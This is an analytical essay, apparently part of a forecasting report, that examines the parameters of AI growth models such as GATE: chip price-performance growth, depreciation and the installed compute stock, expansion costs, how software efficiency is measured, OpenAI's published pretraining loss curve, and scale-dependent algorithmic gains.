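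More recent data show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports inflation-adjusted growth of about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The reported doubling time of 1.7 years confirms that this is an annual increase, equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%. *GATE*'s 27.5% is a continuous rate, equivalent to an annual increase of 32%, compared with Epoch AI's 49%. The innovation-network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues uses 37% a year for hardware. The table treats this as an annual increase, but if it is a continuous rate, the annual increase is 45%.

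| Source | Period or use | Annual increase | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 28% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 26 machine learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 40% | 33% | 2.1 years |
| *GATE* | starting rate in 2025 | 32% | 27.5% | 2.5 years |
| Innovation-network model | model input | 37% | 31% | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 40% | 1.7 years |

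Lower precision probably explains little of the recent speed-up. The newest series measures chips by Total Processing Performance, a unit from American export rules that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision leaves a chip's score unchanged. But the series weights each chip by its share of spending, so it depends on what customers buy. Nvidia took most of that spending, and its chips are relatively expensive, so a shift toward cheaper suppliers would raise the average even if no chip improved.

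The higher rate doesn't show that returns to research have risen, either. With r at 5, a continuous rate of 40% requires cumulative research spending to grow by 8% a year instead of 5%. The AI boom could have caused that faster growth, although cumulative spending responds slowly to larger budgets. Davidson predicted that price-performance would at first double about every three years once investors recognized the potential of AI. Chips have so far improved considerably faster than that, but twelve quarters of data cover only a couple of product generations.

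### Prices, profits and the research that counts

A transistor count is one of several things that determine computation per dollar:

operations per dollar = transistors per chip × operations per transistor ÷ price per chip

Growth rates add, so if transistor counts grew by 35% a year and operations per dollar by 28%, the other two terms together subtracted 7 points a year. Either chips became more expensive or they did less with each transistor. The comparison is rough, because the 35% covers general-purpose processors since 1971, but it suggests that buyers gained less than Moore's law implies. Manufacturers can also add transistors by making a chip larger, which uses more silicon.

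Prices include the seller's profit. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and the maker's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, rises from 60% to 75%. The price rises from $25,000 to $40,000, and operations per dollar fall by 37.5% although the chip is the same. If this happens over three years, it lowers the measured growth rate by about 16 percentage points a year, compared with only 3 if it is spread over sixteen years. The long GPU record is therefore much less vulnerable to this problem than the figure for 2023–2025. Conversely, strong competition could make chips much cheaper without any research. The margin is a real cost to an AI developer, but for the planner in *GATE*, who allocates the whole world's resources, it is mostly a transfer from one company to another, so production cost would be the better measure.

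Even the price of one well-known chip is uncertain. *GATE* puts the H100 at about $30,000 in one passage and $40,000 in another, a gap as large as a year of average progress. Electricity adds little to the cost for now. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour a year of constant use costs about $600, or 2% of the lower price. But if chips became ten times cheaper per operation and still used as much energy per operation, five years of electricity would cost as much as the hardware. Research that only lowers chip prices would then reduce the total cost of computing by much less.

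The research input may be the least certain number of all. To estimate the world's yearly spending on hardware research, *GATE* starts from five listed companies in 2022: Intel with $17.5 billion, TSMC and Nvidia with over $5 billion each, AMD with $5 billion and ASML with $3.4 billion. It then assumes that about a hundred companies do significant research and that the second largest spends half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. This gives about $90 billion, which *GATE* rounds up to $100 billion. The five companies account for only $37 billion, so almost two thirds of the $100 billion is extrapolated. The list leaves out Samsung, which Bloom and colleagues include, and it can't capture the work of companies like Google that design AI chips for their own use.

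The mix of companies affects r because r depends on how fast research grows. An error in the total alone would not change it. Much of Intel's budget goes to processors that are little used in AI, while the teams that design AI chips and their memory started small and have expanded quickly. If the research that matters for AI chips has grown by 10% a year, rather than the 5% Davidson uses for the whole industry, the same improvement in GPUs implies an r below 3.

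## From better chips to installed computing power

A better algorithm can run on every chip already in a data centre, but a better chip design helps only once somebody buys the new chips. Chip research therefore raises effective compute more slowly than software research does, even when both bring the same percentage gain in efficiency. The delay depends on how fast companies add and replace chips.

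### The law of motion

*GATE* describes this with a law of motion, an equation for how a quantity changes over time. It starts from C = S × Q, and since both factors can change, the product rule of calculus gives:

change in C = Q × (change in S) + S × (change in Q)

The stock gains the capacity of newly bought chips and loses the capacity of chips that fail or go out of use. If X is yearly spending on new chips and δ (delta) is the yearly rate of loss, the change in Q is X × H − δ × Q. With g(S) for the growth rate of software efficiency, the whole equation becomes:

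change in C = C × g(S) − δ × C + X × H × S

The term C × g(S) is the gain from better software on all existing chips. The loss, δ × C, is measured in effective operations because when a chip breaks, its share of past software gains is lost too. The last term is the capacity of new chips, which run the latest software from the start.

Suppose the stock is 10^28 FLOP per year, S is 1 and growing at 70% a year, δ is 0.3, and companies spend $5 billion a year on chips, with each dollar buying 10^18 FLOP per year. Software then adds 7 × 10^27 effective FLOP per year, depreciation removes 3 × 10^27 and purchases add 5 × 10^27, for a net gain of 9 × 10^27. If spending on chips stopped, effective compute would still grow at 40% a year. Even a thousandfold rise in hardware efficiency would then have no effect, because H only multiplies purchases in the equation.

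### Doubling S and doubling H

Suppose that software efficiency is constant and that spending on chips is just enough to replace the 30% that wears out, so the stock stays constant. If S doubles, C doubles at once.

If H doubles instead, the same budget buys twice as much new capacity, but the old chips are no faster. The stock eventually settles at twice its former level. The gap to that level shrinks at 30% a year, so after t years the stock is 2 − e^(−0.3t) times its old size. That is 1.26 times after one year, 1.59 after three and 1.95 after ten. Half the gain arrives in the first 2.3 years.

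Software improvements don't require a factory, but assuming they take effect at once is a simplification too. Developers can often apply a faster way of running a finished model within weeks, while a better training method helps only the next model they train.

### A stock that more than triples every year

Companies are currently adding chips much faster than old ones wear out. In a stock that grows at rate g, purchases have to cover both depreciation and growth, so they equal (0.3 + g) × Q. If H doubles, purchases double. Let R be the stock divided by what it would have been without the improvement. Then:

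change in R = (0.3 + g) × (2 − R)

The gap between R and 2 now shrinks at rate 0.3 + g instead of 0.3, because new chips make up a larger share of the stock when it grows quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so g is 1.19. At this rate, the gap closes at 1.49 a year, half the benefit of a better chip arrives in less than six months, and 78% of the capacity in use is less than a year old.

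| Growth of the stock | Time until half the gain arrives | Value of R after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years | 1.26 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1 year | 1.50 |
| 2.25-fold a year | 7.5 months | 1.67 |
| 3.3-fold a year | 5.6 months | 1.78 |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that installed computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with better chips contributing 1.35-fold and higher production 1.65-fold. Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

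These counts include every chip delivered since 2022, whether or not it still works. As long as deliveries grow steadily, including failed chips doesn't affect the growth rate, but with 30% depreciation it would overstate the stock by a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also warns that delivered chips can take extra time to come online.

Chips improve 1.49-fold a year per dollar, so spending must be growing about 2.2-fold a year to produce 3.3-fold growth in capacity. Once budgets level off, better chips alone would make the stock grow 1.5-fold a year, and the halfway point would shift to a year.

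With steady progress, the delay lowers the level of the stock but not its long-run growth rate. On the same figures, the chips now in service have about 73% of the capacity that the money spent on them would buy at today's hardware efficiency. If budgets were constant, that share would be 43%. Both shares stay constant over time, so the stock grows as fast as purchases do. The delay matters most when chip research suddenly speeds up, as it might if AI takes over that research.

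### The cost of expanding quickly

So far, the calculations assume that a dollar always buys H operations per year, however many dollars arrive at once. *GATE* makes rapid expansion more expensive. If n is the new capacity added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost of a unit, compared with its cost without frictions, is:

((1 + a × n)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × n)

The exponent χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise and has a default of 4. The timescale a, two years by default, controls how soon they start to rise.

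| New capacity per year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit compared with no frictions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 150% | 21 times |

Even replacing worn-out chips, the 30% row, more than doubles the cost. The present boom corresponds roughly to the last row.

*GATE* justifies its exponent of 4 only in general terms. It uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital in its economic module and argues that chips need a higher one because their supply chain depends on specialised machines and materials. The events of 2025 suggest that 4 is too high. Tripling a stock equivalent to 5 million H100s within a year, with 30% depreciation, takes about 12.7 million new H100s. These would cost about $380 billion at $30,000 each, but the formula raises the cost to about $7 trillion. The market price also already includes some of the premium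 buyers pay for scarce chips, so applying the multiplier to it counts part of the friction twice.

The problem doesn't show up under the model's default settings because they start from a stock of 10^28 FLOP per year, about a fifteenth of what 5 million H100s could do at peak speed. (*GATE* deliberately counts only a tenth of estimated peak capacity as available for AI.) The starting budget of $200 billion a year makes this small stock grow about 2.7-fold, which looks realistic.

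The formula also bases the penalty on added capacity rather than the number of chips, so a design that doubles each chip's speed carries the same penalty as a doubling of factory output. With the default settings and the current growth rate, this moves the halfway point after a doubling of H from under six months to about 20 months. With a constant stock, it moves from 2.3 years to almost five. That seems too pessimistic, since printing a better design on the same silicon wafers doesn't require a second factory. But the best new designs often require new manufacturing equipment, so the penalty shouldn't be zero.

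In practice, expansion does push up prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis also reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Strong demand would raise prices even if supply were growing slowly, so neither increase measures χ. But both are much smaller than a 21-fold increase in the cost of computing.

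### Factories, product cycles and heat

The two-year timescale comes from the time it takes to build a chip factory, or fab. *GATE* relies on VerWey's 2021 study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which found that fabs took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it becomes about eleven times as large in two years, so most of the added chips must come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. Manufacturers can switch production lines from other products to AI chips, which probably explains how supply has grown so fast, but they will eventually run out of lines to switch.

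New designs take time to reach the market in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, and that two years later quarterly shipments of the H100 and its successor, the H200, had reached 790,000. Only 7% of the estimated 3.6 million shipped by the end of 2024 were shipped in the first four quarters. The start was slow partly because demand surged after the first chips came out.

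The years of research and design before the first shipment come on top of this. There is no good measurement of the whole lag from a laboratory result to a mass-produced chip. In *GATE*, research raises the efficiency of new purchases immediately. Davidson says his model ignores several delays, including lags in deploying AI. If the lag were two years and hardware efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 40%, buyers would always get chips with 45% of the efficiency that the latest research allows. Long-run growth would be the same, but a sudden speed-up in research would not affect the stock for two years. While the stock is growing this fast, that lag is probably a bigger obstacle than the slow replacement of old chips.

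Heat sets a much more distant limit. Almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, and *GATE* assumes that computing can release at most 1% as much heat as the Earth gives off, about a hundred times humanity's present energy use. With highly efficient chips, this allows about 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year. The model replaces Q with a usable stock:

usable stock = Q / (1 + Q / limit)

Nearly all of Q is usable when Q is small, but only half is usable when Q equals the limit, and further chips add less and less usable computing power. A stock equivalent to 15 million H100s can perform about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP per year, so even if it grew 3.3-fold each year, it would take almost 17 years to reach the limit. At the H100's energy efficiency, the same heat would allow only about 7 × 10^34 FLOP per year, which the stock would reach in ten years. The cap applies to physical operations, so better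 software would still raise effective compute in full.

### Do chips really lose 30% a year?

*GATE* takes its depreciation rate from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. The paper reports that the GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing and uses the inverse as the yearly failure rate. That is 0.36, which *GATE* gives as roughly 0.3.

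An average lifetime of 2.8 years is hard to reconcile with the failure records. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, and the other 15,099 were still working when their records ended. The 2.8 years therefore seems to be the average for only the GPUs that failed, in which case a failure rate estimated from it would be too high. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), the study that *GATE* cites, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Few of the newer GPUs failed, so the 4,220 failures imply a rate of roughly 4% a year.

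Even that rate may be too high for typical hardware. In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues attribute most of the failures between late 2015 and early 2017 to a manufacturing defect, a resistor that corroded until it broke the circuit. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke points out that over 95% of the GPUs in Titan's coolest position survived three years. Goedecke also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. An executive has reasons to make old equipment sound durable, but the claim is specific.

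Modern chips break down often, usually without permanent damage. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors in a system with A100s and H100s, and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures. In the law of motion, these failures make a fixed share of the stock unavailable rather than removing a further share every year.

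*GATE* also cites obsolescence as a reason for fast depreciation. An old chip loses resale value when a better one comes out, but it still does as many operations as before, so obsolescence reduces Q only if the owner switches the old chip off. H already accounts for the new chip's advantage, so subtracting the old chip's lost value from Q would count the same progress twice.

Scarce electricity could make owners retire working chips. According to Goedecke, Nvidia's B100 reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. In a data centre at its power limit, each B100 would displace two A100s, so two fifths of the new capacity would only replace old capacity. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that in such data centres H100s will become uneconomic at any rental price once their successors are plentiful.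 It also finds that resale prices don't support useful lives of five or six years. H100 rents rose over the following months, which suggests longer useful lives, although the rise may reflect a temporary shortage. The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Understating depreciation raises reported profits but doesn't change how many operations the chips can do.

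Epoch AI found that developers were still using recent chip designs to train leading models a median of 3.9 years after release. After that, owners can use the chips for inference or smaller training runs, so six years of service is a reasonable guess. If chips last six years, the share lost each year depends on how fast the stock is growing. After six years of 3.3-fold growth a year, the oldest chips are a negligible part of the total, so the only losses that matter are early failures, perhaps 5% a year. The halfway point after a doubling of H then comes at 6.7 months instead of 5.6, a trivial difference.

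Depreciation becomes important when the stock stops growing. If every chip runs for exactly six years, half of a constant stock is replaced within three years, compared with 2.3 years in *GATE*. The size of the stock is affected more. With six-year chips, a constant budget maintains a stock equal to six years of purchases, compared with only 3.3 years of purchases at *GATE*'s 30% annual depreciation. *GATE* would therefore understate the long-run stock by more than two fifths.

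## Software efficiency: how it is measured and whether it is interchangeable with hardware

Researchers have to infer software efficiency, S, from how well finished models perform. Their central estimates of its growth range from less than twofold to about twentyfold a year. This gap matters far more than any uncertainty about chips. Over ten years, S would grow by a factor of about 59,000 at threefold growth a year and ten billion at tenfold.

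### What counts as software

Software here means anything that gets more performance from the same number of operations. The best-known part is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the network. In the mid-2010s many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from the 1990s that processes text one word at a time. They were replaced by the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which can process all the words of a passage at once during training. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, in which each word passes through only part of the network.

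Training methods include the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the choice of how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. Developers also improve the data by filtering web pages, changing the mix of sources and using existing models to write new training text. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed for its own training.

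All this mostly concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers turn the result into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also use extra computation when they run, because they write out intermediate steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute.

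A few useful improvements fall outside the definition of software efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. FlashAttention therefore raises neither S nor the peak speed used to calculate hardware efficiency.

### Fix the performance, then compare the compute

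Researchers measure S by choosing a level of performance on a test, then dividing the compute needed to reach it in an early year by the compute needed in a later year.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured software efficiency this way for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, as the fixed level. Gundlach and colleagues recount that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet with one 44th of the operations. S therefore rose from 1 to 44 in seven years, a factor of about 1.7 per year. That is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown reported.

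Such a clean comparison is rarely possible for language models. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few pairs of models have both known training compute and similar scores. With so little data, a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this would imply a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

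Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much performance has improved. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI works out how much more compute a GPT-3-style model would have needed for that score, and from this estimates that software efficiency has risen by a factor of two to five a year.

Many studies instead fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date across many systems. This uses more of the data but usually assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model of the same year, with about a fiftieth of the operations. If software efficiency triples every year, that gap equals about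 three and a half years of progress. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this kind of error could mean the true growth rate is as little as a ninth of a published estimate.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu analysed published image-recognition results and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 9 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of about 8 months for language models. *GATE* cites all three studies and summarises their halving times as 9 to 16 months, although its appendix also gives the 8-month figure.

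In the innovation-network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, software efficiency grows 110% a year, based on an Epoch AI figure from early 2026. Epoch's figure is about threefold growth a year, so the 110% must be a continuous rate (e^1.1 ≈ 3.0). That suggests the model's 37% for hardware is a continuous rate too.

| What the estimate covers | Halving time of compute needed | Growth of S per year | Continuous rate |
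|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2020 study | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 52% |
| Image recognition, 2022 study | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 92% |
| Language models, 2024 study | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 104% |
| Input to the innovation-network model | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 110% |
| Best guess for 2026, including post-training | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 230% |

The last row is a personal guess from Epoch AI's essay, which gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The recent studies listed in the essay have central estimates from 3 to 20 times a year, and their error bars together range from 1.1 to 300. Even by the threefold estimate, software has been improving almost three times as fast as chip performance per dollar, which has grown at a continuous rate of 40% a year since 2023.

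Tenfold yearly growth in software efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have visibly changed. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, so growth at that rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet both models are Transformers, and their designs differ only in details. The essay offers two compatible explanations. Much of the gain may have come from better data, and some algorithms may have become more valuable simply because developers used them in ever larger training runs.

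### What OpenAI's loss curve can and can't show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Outsiders had never had this kind of data. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next word or symbol a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

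The models were all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

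To turn these losses into effective compute, one needs a scaling law. The usual form is:

loss = floor + k × (effective compute)^(−a)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the rest shrinks as effective compute grows, and *k* depends on the units. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. If *a* is 0.1, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means a sixfold increase in effective compute with a floor of 0, a 17-fold increase with a floor of 0.3 and a 95-fold increase with a floor of 0.5. If *a* is 0.154, the value an influential 2022 study found, the increase with a floor of 0.3 is only sixfold. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists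 this among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged.

The sevenfold acceleration is more robust. The loss, the floor and the exponent each have the same value just before and just after February 2026, so they cancel out of the comparison. If the scaling law holds, the continuous growth rate of effective compute must also have risen about sevenfold.

Growth in effective compute can come from better software or from more computation. The two can't be separated using a loss curve alone, because the scaling law contains only their product. If effective compute rose 17-fold between two models and the newer one used five times as many operations, its software is 3.4 times as efficient. If it used 17 times as many, software contributed nothing. An outsider would need to know the training compute of each model to work out how much of the growth came from software.

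There is also a good case that the break in February reflects the timing of one company's projects. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary research and then used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

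The slow years fit that account. With a floor of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.1, a fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.9 means effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining grew only 1.4-fold a year, while training compute alone grew about fivefold a year across the industry. The data could mislead in other ways. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

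Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores, however, were 127 and 149.

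Capability indexes show no break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written-out reasoning. A growth model that took S from the loss curve would therefore greatly underestimate the software gains of 2023 to 2025, and might overestimate those of 2026.

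### Gains that grow with the training run

In the formula C = S × Q, S is a single number that applies to all computation. A new method that triples S must therefore have the same threefold effect on a student's single chip as in the largest data centre. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with experiments on language models.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, on a small Transformer. Most changes to components such as activation functions, normalization and optimizers saved less than half of the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and multiplying published gains together exaggerates progress. With generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and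 mixtures of experts, the total rose to a factor of about 76. The statistical study by Ho and colleagues had found a factor of 22,000 for roughly the same decade.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast the loss fell as compute rose. The Transformer's loss fell faster, so its efficiency advantage grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated the curves to 2017 training budgets and estimated an advantage of about 77-fold.

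Suppose the loss above the floor falls as T^(−p) for the old design and T^(−q) for the new one, where T is training compute and q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that, to match the new design at compute T, the old design needs more compute by a factor proportional to T^(q/p − 1). That factor is the measured efficiency gain, and it grows with T even without any new inventions.

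A change in how developers divided their budgets had a similar effect. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with its model Chinchilla that the network and the data should grow in proportion. The two rules nearly agree for small models and diverge for large ones, so the correction is worth more in a larger run. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the level of notable models in 2023, the study divides the total gain as follows:

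| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better division between network size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the calculation | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total at 2.1-fold growth a year and compare it with 2.8-fold in the earlier study. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 2.8-fold annual growth over the same eleven years would give a gain of more than 80,000-fold, not 22,000-fold. On equal terms, the annual figures are 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold.

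The study's weak point is its extrapolation, because the largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTM curve is extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute budgets of 2023. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. When the gap between the exponents varies by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total gain, but the total changes. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and put almost no effort into large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

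Ho and colleagues had also looked for scale-dependence. Some versions of their statistical model let the scaling exponents drift over time, but the estimated drift was negligible. This result conflicts less with the experiments than it seems to, because a steady drift describes a single jump in 2017 poorly, and the experiments also found that later improvements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent.

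### Efficient compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the growth rate of S depends on which algorithm defines S = 1. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer, with a mixture of experts, in ever larger runs. This developer's S has two correct growth rates. It grows by about 63% a year when measured in LSTM operations, but has zero growth when measured in ordinary Transformer operations, where it stays at 2 because a mixture of experts gives about a twofold gain at any size.

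In that example, training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the gain over LSTMs rises roughly as T^0.35. A tenfold larger run therefore yields 22 times as much effective compute, because S also rises by a factor of 2.2. In the formula, this increase in S counts as the result of software research, even though it came from buying chips.

An early Transformer is a more sensible baseline for forecasts made today. Relative to that baseline, the last two changes in the table give a factor of 9.6 between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. Including the study's estimates for data (threefold) and tokenizers (1.7-fold) raises this to about 1.9-fold a year.

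Patel and Han (2026) found almost the same rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on combinations of the openly published training recipe and the best open collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. For training runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying is reasonable here because the two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other.

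Both experiments are small, exclude post-training, and cover only public methods, while leading companies also have secret ones. Still, the researchers varied the software themselves under controlled conditions, whereas the statistical studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. A doubling every year is a reasonable lower figure for pretraining, and anyone who proposes a higher one needs to show where the additional gains come from.

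### How large is the bias in practice?

Modelling what happens when S rises and the number of chips stays the same requires a growth rate for S at constant compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this differs from the usual measure. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual measure gives a 3.3-fold gain. If the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

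The bias in this example is about a quarter in logarithmic terms, and Davidson expects it to be small in reality. If companies compare their newest algorithms with those from a few months earlier, both sets include old innovations like the Transformer, whose growing advantage therefore cancels out. Only new methods can inflate the result, and the inflation is limited by how much compute has grown since the last comparison. If a new method's advantage grew as T^0.35, like the Transformer's over LSTMs, tripling compute would inflate its gain by a factor of 1.5.

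This is a good defence of companies' internal figures if they calculate them this way, as Davidson guesses they do. It is a weaker defence of published estimates, which compare models many years apart. In those data, newer models are nearly always larger too, so a gain from size looks like progress over time.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility. Let A be the quality of the algorithms. The conventional assumption for a training run is C = A × T. They contrast it with:

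C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can support. With T at 100, in arbitrary units, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies C by ten, as usual, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T grows as well. Software and hardware would then be complements, and neither could replace the other beyond a point.

They also caution against reading too much into the historical pattern. Developers expected budgets to keep growing, so they may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If budgets had been constant, researchers might have found more improvements suited to a fixed size. This is plausible but hard to test, since the leading companies have never faced constant budgets for long. It also assumes that such improvements exist, and few large ones appeared in the ablations.

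### One number for training and for running

S is supposed to apply to both training and running a model, but developers often give up efficiency in one to gain it in the other. A small network trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends takes less compute to run, but more to train, than a larger network that performs equally well. According to Patel and Han, leading models exceed the recommended amount by up to a hundredfold. This practice lowers an estimate of S based on training compute, although it lets the same chips serve many more users.

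Reasoning models make the opposite trade. They achieve more with a given training run but need more computation for every answer. *GATE* represents this with a separate formula:

capability = effective training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

The "extra running compute" is a multiple of what the model would ordinarily use, and m lies between about 1 and 2. With m at 2, a model trained with 10^30 effective FLOP that spends 100 times as much compute on each answer performs like one trained with 10^31, but the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many answers. Treating this tenfold gain as an increase in S would therefore imply that each digital worker needs a tenth as much compute to run, when it needs a hundred times as much. Each technique can shift only one or two orders of magnitude between training and running, so the hardest tasks still require a large enough training run.

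Distillation raises the same difficulty. It makes existing capabilities far cheaper, which increases the number of tasks AI can do at a profit, but the small model has to learn from a better one. A thirtyfold gain from distillation therefore doesn't bring the next level of capability thirty times closer.

### When data runs short

Using effective compute as a measure also assumes that there is always enough text to train on. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute is proportional to network size times the amount of data, and both should grow in the same proportion. A training run with 100 times as much compute therefore needs ten times as much data. If compute grows fivefold each year, data has to grow by a factor of 2.2 each year.

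The supply of human writing grows much more slowly. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but the model learns less from each repetition. If data is the limit, more chips and better optimizers become less useful while ways to learn more from each page become more useful, and a single S can't express that difference.

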